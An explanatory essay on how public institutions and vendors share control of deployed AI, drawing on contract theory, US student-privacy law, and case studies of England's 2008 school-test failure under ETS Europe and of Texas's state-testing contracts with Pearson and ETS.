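# What past partnerships between vendors and public institutions teach about co-governing deployed AI

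## Public institutions, their vendors and the ways they share control

Schools, universities and government agencies pay private firms and non-profits to write and mark examinations, store pupils' records, publish curricula and, more recently, supply chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The institution answers to the public for what these products do, while the supplier builds and runs them and decides when to change them. Officials struggled with this division of responsibility for decades before AI arrived. AI makes it harder to manage, because a supplier can change a system overnight for every customer at once, and because nobody can list in advance everything the system might tell a pupil.

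Any deal between a vendor and a public institution involves three groups. The *vendor* is the company or non-profit that supplies the product under contract. The *public customer* is the school district, university, state agency or government that buys it. The third group is the people who live with the product, such as pupils, teachers or citizens claiming a benefit, who did not choose it and mostly cannot refuse it. *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that an AI-enabled security camera system in one Baltimore County school mistook a bag of chips for a gun. A pupil affected by that mistake has no contract with the vendor or the school district.

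AI often adds a fourth party, the *frontier model provider*, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains the most capable general-purpose models and sells access to them. The firm that signs the contract may be a reseller or a small start-up whose product runs on one of these models. The public customer may then have no direct dealings with the company whose choices matter most.

*Co-governance* is an arrangement in which the vendor and the public customer both hold real power over how a product behaves after it is in use. A rough test is whether the customer can stop, delay or change something in the running product without the vendor's agreement. Ordinary purchasing fails this test because, after delivery, the customer has only the rights written into the contract. Consultation also fails, since a vendor that convenes a panel of teachers can ignore their advice. Regulation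 involves real power, but the regulator stands outside the deal and sets rules for every seller, whether or not it buys anything itself. The border with regulation is the least clear of the three, because a state that buys for millions of pupils can shape a whole market through its contract terms.

### Why contracts leave gaps

A customer cannot keep full control of a service through a contract, because no real contract covers every situation that might arise. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, the economists Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) show that if a government could write a complete contract, it would not matter whether it hired its own staff or paid a private firm, since either would deliver exactly what the contract specified. In practice, somebody has to decide whatever the contract does not settle, and Hart and colleagues call this right *residual control*. It belongs to the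 owner of the asset that provides the service (the prison, the hospital, the school) or to whoever has bought the right to operate it for a time.

In their model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which usually lowers quality somewhat, or into raising quality, which usually costs money. Both sides can see the results, but neither could prove them to a court, so a contract cannot depend on them. A public employee needs the government's approval for either kind of change. A private contractor can cut costs without approval but must renegotiate to be paid for improving quality, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally.

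As an invented example, suppose a vendor runs a tutoring service for a state and can save 4√*e* million dollars by spending *e* million on cutting its costs. Each dollar saved reduces the value of the tutoring by 75 cents, in ways the contract does not cover. The vendor chooses the *e* that maximises 4√*e* − *e*, which is 4, so it spends $4 million, saves $8 million and gains $4 million. The pupils lose $6 million worth of tutoring, which leaves the vendor and pupils together $2 million worse off, although the vendor has not breached the contract. If the vendor had to bear the loss of quality itself, it would maximise √*e* − *e*, spend only $250,000, and leave the two together $250,000 better off. The vendor also has too little incentive to improve the service. If it thinks of an improvement worth $8 million, it expects to get only $4 million of that through bargaining, so it looks for improvements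 less hard than it should.

Hart and colleagues conclude from their model that private provision always costs less, while its quality may be higher or lower. Contracting out is better where cost-cutting does little harm, as in garbage collection, or where the buyer can test performance, as with weapons. In-house provision is better where cost-cutting does serious harm, provided that there is little to gain from innovation or that public employees are as keen to improve things as a contractor. The model gives no clear answer for schools, but Hart and colleagues suspect that the case for private schools is strong where parents choose the school, since a bad school then loses pupils. That reasoning does not apply to a chatbot that a district has picked for all its pupils.

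Prisons were the main application, and their contracts were written with some care. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, and one Tennessee contract required the operator to win the association's accreditation within two years and to accept three government employees permanently on site. The standards were exact about the number of meals and their calories, but vague about the use of force and the quality of guards, where they mostly required a written policy without specifying what it should be. The savings came from these vaguer areas. Private prisons were perhaps 10 percent cheaper, which is about what one would expect if labour makes up two-thirds of costs and public guards earn some 15 percent more. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The state's evaluators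 played down the gap because the prisons may have reported incidents differently, and three prisons are a tiny sample, so the figures are suggestive at best.

Most of what makes an AI tutor good is hard to specify in a contract. A contract can fix hours of availability and response times, but it is much harder to specify how patiently the tutor should treat a confused twelve-year-old, or when it should refuse to write a student's essay. A provider can also save money by sending some questions to a smaller, cheaper model.

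One assumption of Hart and colleagues' 1997 model fits AI badly, though. The model assumes that each side is stuck with the other and that the contractor has no other buyer for the service, but a frontier model provider has many. It loses little if a single district withholds payment, so the district probably bargains from a weaker position than an equal split implies.

### Exit, voice and law

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people let down by an organisation can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain and negotiate, which he called *voice*. Complaints carry more weight when the customer could plausibly leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. Hirschman's example was parents who move their children to private schools, leaving the public schools without their sharpest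 critics. Something similar may happen among public customers if wealthy districts with good lawyers drop a poor product and leave the rest to argue with the vendor.

Leaving a vendor is often expensive for a public institution. *Lock-in* is a dependence on a vendor so deep that leaving would be worse than accepting unwelcome terms. In schools, it builds up as teachers learn one system, lessons come to rely on it and years of records accumulate in its format. Hart and colleagues note that a government can discipline contractors by switching among similar ones, but this works only while switching remains affordable.

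Public institutions need expertise to influence their vendors' products. The Federation of American Scientists warns that many American school districts lack the capacity to judge vendors' claims about what a product achieves, or to negotiate contracts that protect them against bias, privacy breaches and lock-in. Such a district can complain, but it will struggle to say precisely what should change.

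Law is a third means of influence, alongside Hirschman's exit and voice. A customer can sue on its contract, and a regulator or a court can act under a statute whether or not the customer is willing to. Law matters most where leaving costs too much and the vendor ignores complaints, but it is slow and has no effect until somebody uses it. Pupils and their parents have less influence than the customer through all three means. They can rarely leave, often have no right to sue, and can complain to the vendor only through teachers, school boards and elections.

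### Three ways to lose control

*Capture* occurs when a public body's decisions come to serve the vendor's interests instead of the public's. Bribery is the crudest route, and Hart and colleagues show why it favours contracting out. A firm can pay a bribe out of the profits it expects from a contract, but a would-be public prison warden has no secure future income to bribe with, because the next official can replace him. In their model, a corrupt politician therefore always prefers contracting out, even when it is wasteful.

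Hart and colleagues give a milder, real example. The wife of a Tennessee governor invested early, and profitably, in a private prison company that later became deeply involved in the state's prisons with the governor's endorsement. This does not prove that anyone made a decision because of the shares, but it shows how a vendor's fortunes and an official's can become entangled without a bribe. Officials can also bias decisions the other way by keeping work in-house to please public employees who vote, and Hart and colleagues treat this patronage as an equally real distortion.

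A *chain of accountability* is the sequence of bodies, from the vendor up to elected officials, each answerable to the next for the result. One such chain failed at an immigration detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, run by the company ESMOR. ESMOR won the contract by heavily underbidding a rival, in part by assuming lower wages. The contract specified the kinds of workers ESMOR should hire, but its terms still allowed the company to hire people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. ESMOR also broke the contract's training requirements. It told its guards not to share information with the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) officials who worked on the premises, and once encouraged the agency to reassign an officer who had complained. When a riot broke out on 18 June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. In its own report, the INS blamed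 ESMOR's corner-cutting, but Hart and colleagues read the same report as showing that the agency had not done what it could to enforce the contract. The chain therefore failed at both the company and the agency, and a better-drafted contract alone would not have prevented this.

An organisation that collects data for one purpose may also go on to use it for another, which the rule of *purpose limitation* forbids. In autumn 2026 the US Treasury announced a plan to take ownership of several databases on student aid, part of a wider shift of that work away from the Education Department. *Trump Admin Moves to Consolidate Student Aid Data at Treasury* (Blake, 2026) reports that legal experts and student advocates argue the move violates federal privacy law, and that a department official dismissed their concerns. No vendor is involved, which makes the principle easier to see. Applicants gave details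 of their family finances to get help with college costs. If the Treasury uses the data only to run student aid, the purpose has arguably not changed, but any other use would clearly change it. Most disputes over purpose limitation are about how broadly to define the original purpose.

### Where a customer can act on an AI product

An AI product consists of several layers, and the customer's power differs at each. The usual arrangement for a chatbot that runs on a frontier provider's servers looks roughly like this:

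| Layer | What it is | Who normally controls it | What a public customer can usually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text and other material from which the model learned | The frontier model provider | Bar the provider, by contract, from adding its users' conversations |
| Model | The trained system that produces the answers | The frontier model provider | Choose among the models on offer |
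| System instructions | Standing text that the model receives ahead of each user's message | The provider, and the firm that builds the chatbot | Write some of them, or ask to see them |
| Product settings | Switches for matters such as age limits, web search and staff access | The customer's administrators, within options and defaults that the provider sets | Change them directly |
| Logs | The stored record of conversations | The provider or the firm that builds the chatbot | Read, export or delete them, as far as contract and product allow |
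| Updates | Changes to the model or to its default settings | The frontier model provider | Ask for notice, or stay on an older version for a limited time |

The customer can directly change the settings and part of the system instructions, but this gives it less control than it would have over ordinary software. A spreadsheet does what its settings dictate, while a model usually, but not always, follows its instructions. A customer that instructs an AI tutor to "never give the full answer to homework" still has to test whether the tutor complies.

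Residual control matters most when the provider updates a model. A *model update* is a change by the provider to a deployed model or its default settings. A district may test an AI tutor in August, approve it, and find in October that it responds differently to the same instructions. Unless the contract covers updates, the provider alone decides when this happens. A customer can avoid the problem by running a model on its own machines, using weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that are free to download. It then controls the logs and the timing of updates, but not the choice of training data, and it takes on the cost, the security work and the blame for failures.

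Pupils' work can become training data, and lawmakers have started to argue about this use in particular. *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training* (Willis, 2026) reports that the state's education department has proposed a student privacy rule that would permit some AI training and would not apply retroactively to existing vendor contracts. The exemption for existing contracts may matter more than the permission, because contracts that districts signed before anyone thought about AI training would continue to govern how vendors use pupils' work.

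### American rules on pupils' data

Two federal laws set the baseline in the United States. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), schools that receive federal education money may not release a pupil's education records without a parent's written consent, unless an exception applies. Most classroom software depends on the exception for "school officials". The U.S. Department of Education's guidance *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?* lists teachers, principals, counsellors, attorneys, clerical staff and certain outsiders. The department added contractors to the regulation through a rulemaking published in the Federal Register (2008).

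EdLaw's *Disclosure conditions, the school-official exception, and redisclosure* reproduces the federal school-official exception in force on 1 September 2026. The exception lets a school treat a vendor as a school official on three conditions. The vendor must do a job for which the school "would otherwise use employees". It must be "under the direct control of the agency or institution" in how it uses and maintains the records. It must also accept limits on sharing the information, and may use it "only for the purposes for which the disclosure was made". This last requirement is a form of purpose limitation, but the exception does not mention AI training.

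"Direct control" gives a school much less than residual control. Under the Education Department's guidance, a contract can satisfy the direct-control condition, and in some cases so can the product's terms of service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026). A school can thus have "direct control" on paper by accepting terms that the vendor drafted. Once vendors have removed everything that identifies a pupil, they may also disclose records without consent, including data such as how long pupils took over a task. Parents cannot sue to enforce the law. The department investigates complaints, and its ultimate sanction is to cut off federal funds, which hurts the school.

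The Future of Privacy Forum defends the exception in *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?*, comparing the vendor to the firm behind a bank's website, which acts for the bank whenever a customer checks a balance. The forum concedes that it is fair to ask whether schools impose proper contracts and controls. The comparison holds as long as schools do, and the districts that cannot judge a vendor's claims seem the least likely to impose them.

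The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 applies to companies that run online services for children under 13 or knowingly collect their data. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires these companies to notify parents and obtain verifiable consent before collecting, using or disclosing a child's personal information. Parents can review the data, have it deleted and stop further collection. Companies may not require a child to provide more information than an activity reasonably needs. They had until 22 April 2026 to comply with the amended rule.

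The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act does not explicitly mention schools, K-12 Dive notes. The Federal Trade Commission has long allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf, but only through guidance. In a 2022 policy statement, it added the condition that a vendor collecting data on a school's authority may not use the data for any other commercial purpose, including marketing and advertising.

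In January 2024 the commission proposed writing the school's power to consent into the rule. It dropped the idea from the final version to avoid a conflict with the Education Department's planned changes to its FERPA regulations, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025). Those changes would cover disclosures to vendors, and the department scheduled its proposal for September 2026, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026). Meanwhile, the commission enforces COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

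## England's 2008 school tests: ETS Europe and the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority

A public customer can have strong contractual rights over a vendor and still have little control in practice. England's 2008 school tests are an unusually well-documented example. About 1.2 million pupils, mostly aged 11 and 14, sat the National Curriculum tests (often called Sats) that May, and schools expected the results by 8 July. Many results came late, some by months. The vendor was ETS Europe, a subsidiary of an American non-profit that runs examinations worldwide, and its customer was the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority (QCA), the public body responsible for the tests. QCA had a robust contract and up to 70 people working alongside the vendor, yet it did not tell ministers that the results would be late until 30 June, eight days before the deadline.

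Two long investigations cover the failure. For the government and the exams regulator, the former chief schools inspector Lord Sutherland (2008), in *The Sutherland Inquiry*, traced it from the choice of vendor to the missed deadline. The House of Commons Children, Schools and Families Committee's *Policy and delivery* (2009) is mainly about the government's own part. Between them they make it possible to follow the chain of accountability link by link:

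| Body | Role in the 2008 tests | Answered to | First clear warning it passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS Europe | Moved the papers, trained the markers, processed the results | QCA, through its National Assessment Agency | 26 June |
| National Assessment Agency | Managed the ETS contract, as a division of QCA | QCA's chief executive and board | 26 June |
| QCA | Had to deliver the tests | The Secretary of State for Children, Schools and Families | 30 June |
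| The department's ministers | Set testing policy and the budget | Parliament | 4 July |
| Ofqual, the new exams regulator | Checked the quality and delivery of the tests | On paper QCA's board; in the department's view, ministers | 16 June, to the department |

### How ETS won the contract

QCA had reason to choose carefully. Some results were late in 2004 and nearly late again in 2005. Each year about 10,000 people, most of them working or retired teachers, had to mark some 9.8 million papers in the eight weeks between the tests and the results. Ken Boston, QCA's chief executive, called the process a "cottage industry".

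The search for a new supplier began in March 2006, led by consultants from PricewaterhouseCoopers, and its procedure was hard to fault. Six suppliers applied, three reached the final round and one of those dropped out. Assessors first scored the two remaining bids without seeing the prices. ETS scored higher in every area, and its bid was also cheaper. Two government reviews passed the process, and when QCA's board approved ETS in December 2006, its chairman suggested using the exercise as a case study in best practice. ETS signed a contract on 30 January 2007 to run the tests from 2008 to 2012.

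The checks on ETS were mostly about whether it might run out of money. The consultants looked at its credit rating, three years of accounts and the previous twelve months of press coverage, and two large existing customers gave references that contained no complaints. Nobody found that a marking error by ETS had wrongly failed more than 4,000 would-be teachers in the United States and led to $11 million in compensation. The *New York Times* had reported the error in July 2004, so a search of the previous year's coverage was unlikely to find it. Michael Gove, then the opposition's education spokesman, later sent Sutherland the press reports.

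QCA had also asked bidders whether they had lost a large contract, or paid penalties on one, because of poor performance. ETS answered no. QCA later pointed out that ETS had lost the contract to run the admissions test for American business schools after several administrative errors. PricewaterhouseCoopers replied that the test's owner had said it left for better technology and a lower price, so ETS's answer may have been accurate and the question too narrow. Sutherland thought QCA should have looked into ETS's reputation and record as well as its finances, though he accepted that a procurement decision based on press claims could be challenged.

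ETS also underestimated how many staff it needed. It expected to need about 60 people and ended up using more than 400, and Sutherland found no sign that anyone at QCA had questioned its staffing plans. Government officials who read both bids did complain of ETS's "over-reliance on perfect school/marker behaviour", but they had no vote. ETS does not look much like the cost-cutting contractor in Hart and colleagues' model, because it added staff when the job proved bigger than expected. But many of them were flown in for short periods from America and elsewhere in Europe, and they left before they had learned how English schools worked.

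### A strong contract with loose schedules

QCA's lawyers had negotiated a long list of rights. If ETS missed key dates through its own fault, it owed QCA money, and its American parent guaranteed both the work and the debts. ETS had to warn QCA as soon as a deadline was in doubt. QCA could end the contract for a serious breach or without cause, and in some circumstances it could "step in" and run the service itself. QCA used some of this power early, withholding a payment in June 2007 when ETS failed to produce documents on time.

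The schedules, which set out the detail of the service, were weaker. ETS needed QCA's approval for new ways of working but not for ones that copied existing practice, and the contract did not define existing practice for training markers. ETS had planned to train experienced markers online. In a pilot, fewer than a third of the markers surveyed were satisfied or neutral about this, so QCA went back to the face-to-face sessions of earlier years. QCA saw this as a return to normal, but ETS saw it as a change to what had been agreed and filed a formal change request on 12 February 2008, which QCA rejected on 14 April. ETS then had to arrange extra sessions in a hurry, and one senior marker had to redirect colleagues to a different city the night before a meeting.

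Sutherland thought the change procedure had worked, since it brought the disagreement into the open. That seems generous, because two months is a long time in a test cycle that allows eight weeks for marking.

### Reports and systems that nobody had tried out

The 2008 contract was the first to promise QCA a daily view of marking progress. ETS wrote the specifications for the reports in December 2007, eleven months after signing, and QCA was still adding requirements in May 2008, the month of the tests. The only rehearsal that might have produced the reports, a trial with 25 schools, dealt mostly with moving parcels and did not test the reports. Sutherland concluded that the specifications were drawn up without a full understanding of which systems would supply the data.

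The department had a form of *acceptance test*, a trial that a product must pass before the customer uses or pays for it. The first batch of data had to cover every registered pupil without error. But the batch was not due until late May, after the pupils had sat the tests, so rejecting it could not stop the tests from going ahead. The department went on to reject batch after batch.

Some of the reports were obviously wrong. One showed that couriers had collected papers from 27,000 markers, when there were about 10,000. In a spreadsheet that the National Assessment Agency gave Ofqual, a formula set the number of parcels sent out equal to the number that needed sending, so the spreadsheet would have shown every parcel as sent whatever had happened.

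Other reports were accurate enough but left out important information. ETS's progress report of 15 June listed marking as 69.3 percent complete overall and 55.4 percent complete for the 14-year-olds' English papers, but gave only one average daily rate for all subjects combined. At a steady pace from mid-May, marking would have finished around the end of June overall but not until about 10 July for the English papers, two days after schools were due to receive their results. Anyone with the two percentages could have roughly estimated this, but the combined rate made all the marking look on schedule.

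Nobody had run the whole system from start to finish either. ETS had promised end-to-end testing in its bid, and government reviewers pressed for the testing again in autumn 2007. The trial slipped from February 2008 to April and then to May, when ETS said that running it might endanger the live system, and the agency accepted this.

A full trial might have caught the problems with the school attendance registers. In 2008 schools had to submit these online for the first time, and more than one in ten did not complete them. ETS's system would not accept a mark for a pupil without a completed register, so markers with finished papers could not enter their marks. ETS fixed this by recording the pupils missing from the registers as present. The system then treated papers as due from pupils who had been off sick, and markers had to ring an overloaded helpline to sort out each case. In July, when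 gaps in the data were stopping schools from seeing any results, ETS displayed every missing result as an absence. Some pupils who had sat the test but whose papers were still unmarked therefore appeared to their schools as absent. Each fix was reasonable on its own, but the agency admitted that it had not foreseen how badly the incomplete registers would affect the later stages.

Ofqual learned more by visiting ETS's warehouse in Dewsbury in late July. ETS had given assurances that it had audited the warehouse, but Ofqual's staff found 453 parcels containing unmarked papers there. Ofqual roughly estimated that the papers belonged to 16,000 pupils.

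### Agency staff who did the vendor's work

After the late results of 2004, Mike Beasley, a member of QCA's board, had recommended that the agency's staff sit alongside the vendor's so that they could see what was happening for themselves and not rely on the figures they were given. By December 2007 the agency had a team of up to ten at ETS's office in Watford. By April 2008 it had about 70 people supporting ETS, some of them temporary. They set up marking centres, answered a backlog of emails from markers and drafted ETS's messages to them. Boston put the extra staff costs at around £580,000.

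QCA was taking on more and more of ETS's work without gaining any more power over it, so the arrangement only slightly resembled co-governance. Formally stepping in would have transferred control, but QCA did not do so before the deadline. It said afterwards that stepping in would have released ETS from its obligations, and that by then it was too late for anyone else to finish on time. Sutherland doubted the second explanation, since there must have been some earlier date at which stepping in would have worked.

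Each side could blame the other. ETS had been complaining of micro-management since July 2007. Sutherland thought that ETS came to depend on the agency's help, and that the agency may have lost the ability to judge the work objectively once it was partly responsible for it. David Gee, the agency's managing director, recognised the risk of "overstepping the mark" between monitoring a vendor and doing the vendor's job.

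### Who knew what, and when

ETS knew by mid-May that marking had started late. It told the Commons committee in September that it had realised the accumulated problems could mean a delay of months, but had expected to make up the time by adding people. It did not tell the agency about the possible delay. Around 20 June the agency discovered that markers had returned a very large number of papers unmarked, more than 100,000 by Gee's account, and on 25 June it reminded ETS of its duty to warn. ETS replied the next day that it expected to have at least 85 percent of the English results by the deadline. As late as 3 July, ETS's president emailed Gee, "I think we are going to complete".

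The agency had less excuse for being surprised, because it had rated the quality of ETS's work as a red or amber risk in its internal papers for most of 2007. On 14 May 2008 Gee wrote to ETS that he was "very concerned" about the marking timetable. A week later he told QCA's board that the tests had gone well in schools, that ETS had had some difficulty supporting markers, and that the agency was working closely with ETS.

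Nobody seems to have set out to deceive the board. The agency had rescued the tests in 2005, 2006 and 2007 by sending people in and working nights, and it expected to do so again. Boston summed up its attitude as "don't go running to the board with a red risk, deal with it". Gee explained that a risk that a project team rated red could become amber higher up, where it competed with QCA's other concerns, including redundancies and a move to Coventry. QCA kept late test results at amber on its strategic risk register for thirteen months, and in June 2008 its notes on preventing them still referred to the previous contractor.

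Ministers heard mostly good news as a result. The Secretary of State, Ed Balls, said he was told on 2 June that things were on track. On 17 June Gee and Boston met the schools minister, Jim Knight, and Gee reassured him. The day before, Ofqual had written to the department that there was a "high risk" of schools not getting their results on time. Officials had asked for the briefing, and Ofqual sent a copy to Gee but not to Boston, who said he should have been told. The regulator and the agency had been sharing their concerns with each other for months, but neither had told Boston, who was in charge of QCA.

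The department had plenty of information. Its officials sat as observers at QCA's board and at the fortnightly meetings with ETS. They rated preparations for the tests red in February 2008 and amber again in March, and in May one of the department's data analysts complained that they still didn't know how many markers had trained. But its top civil servant, David Bell, thought it would have been wrong to "second-guess" QCA, which the department treated as a trusted partner.

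Boston argued that even if he had been warned in early June, he could only have postponed the results. Sutherland answered that postponing sooner would still have been better, because the markers would have had more time to finish.

### The settlement, and a vendor that had gone home

Schools received most of the 11-year-olds' results from 15 July and some of the 14-year-olds' a few days later. A significant number of pupils waited until after the summer holidays, and the committee's members knew of results still outstanding in spring 2009. The quality of the marking seems to have suffered less than the timetable, as Ofqual found no evidence of widespread problems that would justify withholding the national figures.

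On 15 August QCA and ETS announced that they were ending the contract by agreement. ETS paid QCA £19.5 million and cancelled about £4.6 million in invoices and charges, which made the settlement worth about £24.1 million in total. QCA owed nothing for the later years of the contract. The settlement was with QCA, so it did not cover the many hours that schools had spent chasing results.

Sutherland credited the legal terms for this outcome. They let QCA leave the contract lawfully and recover money, which is roughly what a well-drafted contract can do after a failure, but they did not help QCA foresee the failure.

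ETS withdrew its staff from the country soon after the contract ended and gave Sutherland neither documents nor interviews for his inquiry. He extended the deadline of his general call for evidence for ETS. When ETS seemed to believe that an embargo prevented it from taking part, he had Boston write to say that there was none. ETS still declined, and Sutherland had no other way to make a foreign company cooperate. QCA's summary of the contract's main features includes a duty on ETS to supply information for choosing its successor, but no duty to help anyone find out what had gone wrong. QCA would probably have found it easier to win such a duty before the settlement than after it.

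The MPs did better because they moved faster. They began asking questions on 7 July, the day the government announced Sutherland's appointment, and interrupted their summer recess to question ETS on 10 September. Sutherland relied heavily on that session. ETS, which later ran state tests in Texas, never again gave formal evidence in public about the failure.

### Who was to blame

Sutherland told Public Finance that "the main blame is with the company who signed the contract and didn't deliver" (*Contractor blamed for Sats fiasco*). He put QCA second, for not paying enough attention as problems came up. Boston offered to resign after reading the report, and QCA then suspended both him and Gee.

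ETS apologised publicly, and in a letter to Sutherland it agreed that its management of the project had not been effective. But it also blamed QCA, telling the MPs that the agency had been slow to decide on online training, had held back useful information about how things had been done before, and had refused a larger trial of the parcel system. Sutherland found nothing to support the last claim, and QCA said that ETS had chosen the scale of the trial itself after receiving contact details for 150 schools. There is better evidence for ETS's complaint that the agency had lost the people who understood the deal. A departmental note of December 2007 records that QCA had recently lost key managers in marking, data and logistics.

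ETS's strongest argument was that it had hidden nothing, since agency staff sat in its office and saw the same figures it did. This is partly true, and awkward for QCA, but it is a poor defence because the figures were wrong. Sutherland also concluded that ETS had withheld information about risks. This is the least secure of his main findings, because he had to infer it largely from QCA's papers without seeing ETS's own plans. The case against QCA is firmer because it rests on QCA's own documents.

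The Children, Schools and Families Committee also blamed the department, concluding that it had made failure more likely by interfering too much in the detail. Boston told the MPs that the department's observers let QCA know what ministers would or would not accept, so QCA ended up negotiating its advice before giving it. He also said that the department had refused since 2004 to let markers work on screen. Balls replied that QCA itself had turned the idea down, and quoted a public statement by Gee from 2005. Boston answered that the statement had been written to cover up a dispute with the government. If so, Balls was relying on a letter meant to hide QCA's disagreement.

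On-screen marking is the best evidence that the department's choices contributed to the failure. The department wanted marks for each question, not just a total for each paper. ETS had markers mark on paper and then enter every mark by hand on a website, which one marker said took at least 20 clicks per pupil. The committee thought this mix of paper and on-screen marking clearly did not work. But ETS had proposed the method itself, and much of the delay came from its other systems.

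In its November 2009 reply to the Children, Schools and Families Committee, the government rejected the charge of interference and pointed out that QCA had never advised ministers that the tests were undeliverable. That is a fair point against Boston, who told the MPs that he regretted not resigning in 2006, when he could see that he would not get the reforms he thought necessary. He was also defending his own record by the time he gave that evidence. Sutherland thought the observers had challenged QCA too little, while the committee thought they had influenced it too much. Both can be right, because the observers were in a position to steer QCA's advice but did not use that position to ask whether the marking would be finished.

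The government also noted that QCA had returned 99.91 percent of results on time in 2009, and partly credited changes that Sutherland had recommended. But the government had abolished the national tests for 14-year-olds in October 2008, which removed about half of the pupils from the tests, as well as the English papers for which QCA had always struggled to find markers.

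## Texas state tests: Pearson, ETS and machine scoring

QCA parted with ETS after a single testing season. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the state's school tests, has worked with a succession of vendors since the 1980s, so its record better shows whether a public customer learns from experience. Its main test, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), covers pupils from third grade through high school. Pupils who fail may have to take remedial classes. The results also count toward A-to-F grades for schools and districts, and after several years of failing grades the state can replace a district's elected school board.

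### Pearson and a contract the agency could not price

Pearson, a British education company, was the Texas Education Agency's only testing contractor from the 1980s until 2015 (Hilsenbeck, 2015). By 2013 its contract was worth $462 million, 61 percent of the value of all the agency's contracts. That July the State Auditor's Office published a review of how the agency supervised the contract. The auditors found that Pearson had delivered and graded the tests on time, but that the agency had no comprehensive written procedures for monitoring the contract and the staff in charge of it lacked required training in contract management (The Texas Tribune, *State Auditor Finds Lacking Oversight of Testing Contract*, 2013).

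The most serious finding was that the contract did not itemise services and prices in enough detail for the agency to judge whether a change in price was reasonable. Lawmakers had just passed House Bill 5, which overhauled high-school testing. Texas could legally change what it bought, but the agency had to rely on Pearson, which stood to lose money, for the only estimate of how much the change would cost or save.

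Critics thought the explanation was political. The education historian Ravitch (2013) publicised the commentator Jason Stanford's point that the legislature had cut required high-school testing by 67 percent while Pearson cut its budget by less than 2 percent. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the contract was already about three years old and also covered tests for younger pupils. But without itemised prices, the agency could not say how much it should have saved.

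Stanford also attributed Pearson's lack of accountability to its financial ties with the state government. The agency identified 11 former employees who had worked on student assessment and later joined Pearson. A contract amendment in May 2011 had removed the requirements that Pearson tell the agency when it planned to hire such people and keep them off projects they had handled as officials. The agency had also failed to make sure that staff working on the contract filled in conflict-of-interest forms. These findings show that the agency had largely stopped checking for conflicts, but not that a conflict changed any decision. Dan Patrick, who chaired the state Senate's education committee, criticized what he saw as Pearson's excessive influence on policy. The audit's findings on hiring and paperwork do not settle that complaint, because lobbying is different from recruiting former officials.

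The education commissioner, Michael Williams, replied that the agency had been "an effective steward and watchdog" and that the contract had shrunk by $6 million since the original bid. He promised to adopt the auditors' recommendations at once. Pearson's best defence was the audit's finding that the tests were on time. In October 2014 the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission, the legislature's review body, judged in their *Texas Education Agency Staff Report* that the agency's oversight had improved but needed further work.

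### ETS and the price of failure

In May 2015 the agency announced that it would split the work between ETS and Pearson, with Pearson keeping a much smaller share. ETS, whose European subsidiary had failed in England seven years earlier, won a contract worth $280 million, according to Education Week's *Texas Penalizes Vendor ETS After Glitches Mar Testing* (2016).

In ETS's first testing season, pupils' online answers disappeared after they logged out on the first day of the March 2016 tests, The Texas Tribune (2016) reported. Some had logged out deliberately, while the system had logged others out after 30 minutes of inactivity or a lost internet connection. Most of the affected exams belonged to special-education pupils. More than 14,000 pupils lost answers, according to Community Impact (2016). Dropped connections and long pauses are common in schools, so a realistic trial would probably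 have exposed the fault.

That August the new commissioner, Mike Morath, imposed $20.7 million in penalties on ETS. The Texas Tribune's *Embattled STAAR Test Vendor Facing $20 Million Fine* (2016) lists $5.7 million in *liquidated damages* and $15 million that ETS had to invest from its own money in areas including online testing, shipping and scoring. Liquidated damages are sums, fixed in a contract in advance, that a vendor pays for stated failures, so the customer does not have to prove in court how much a lost answer cost it.

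The damages came to about 2 percent of the contract's value. The $15 million went into ETS's own operations, so ETS presumably kept some of the benefit. ETS apologised for "operational shortcomings" and told Morath it had also spent about $20 million on support for districts, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Assessment Fallout*.

Online testing failed again in spring 2018. According to The Texas Tribune, slow connections affected 41,702 pupils in April, a further 58,743 had slowdowns or other trouble, and Morath threw out 71,000 results. The liquidated damages were $100,000, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Commissioner Morath announces response to online testing issues*. That was about $1 for each affected pupil, against roughly $400 for each pupil who lost answers in 2016. This comparison overstates the difference in treatment, because the 2016 damages also covered other failures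 and a slow test is less serious than a lost one. Still, the penalty fell by 98 percent while the number of pupils affected rose about sevenfold.

There is little sign that the 2016 penalties made the tests reliable. ETS had been told to invest in online testing, which broke down in 2018. The second failure was milder for most pupils, and nobody can know how 2018 would have gone without the extra spending. The agency shielded pupils and schools from the consequences by letting schools decide whether affected fifth and eighth graders moved up a grade, and by leaving affected results out of a school's rating unless they raised it, according to The Texas Tribune (2018).

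The Texas Education Agency replaced ETS only when the contracts came up for award. It gave the work from September 2021 to Cambium Assessment and Pearson (*Award of Student Assessment Contracts*, 2020). Cambium would receive $262 million over three years to run and score all the tests on one platform, and Pearson $126 million to write them (The Texas Tribune, *Texas hires two companies to run STAAR, moving toward statewide online testing*). ETS's earlier failures may have counted against it, but it had kept most of the work for five years after the first of them. Texas also had few vendors to choose from. It had moved most of its testing from Pearson to ETS, then brought Pearson back when it dropped ETS.

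### How the scoring engine works with people

Starting in the 2022–23 school year, Texas law capped multiple-choice questions at 75 percent of a test's points. Pupils wrote about 15.8 million answers on the 2024 tests, and the agency had 21 days to return the results, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The agency estimated that scoring everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Morath had told legislators that he would need automated scoring unless they provided more money, and apparently they did not.

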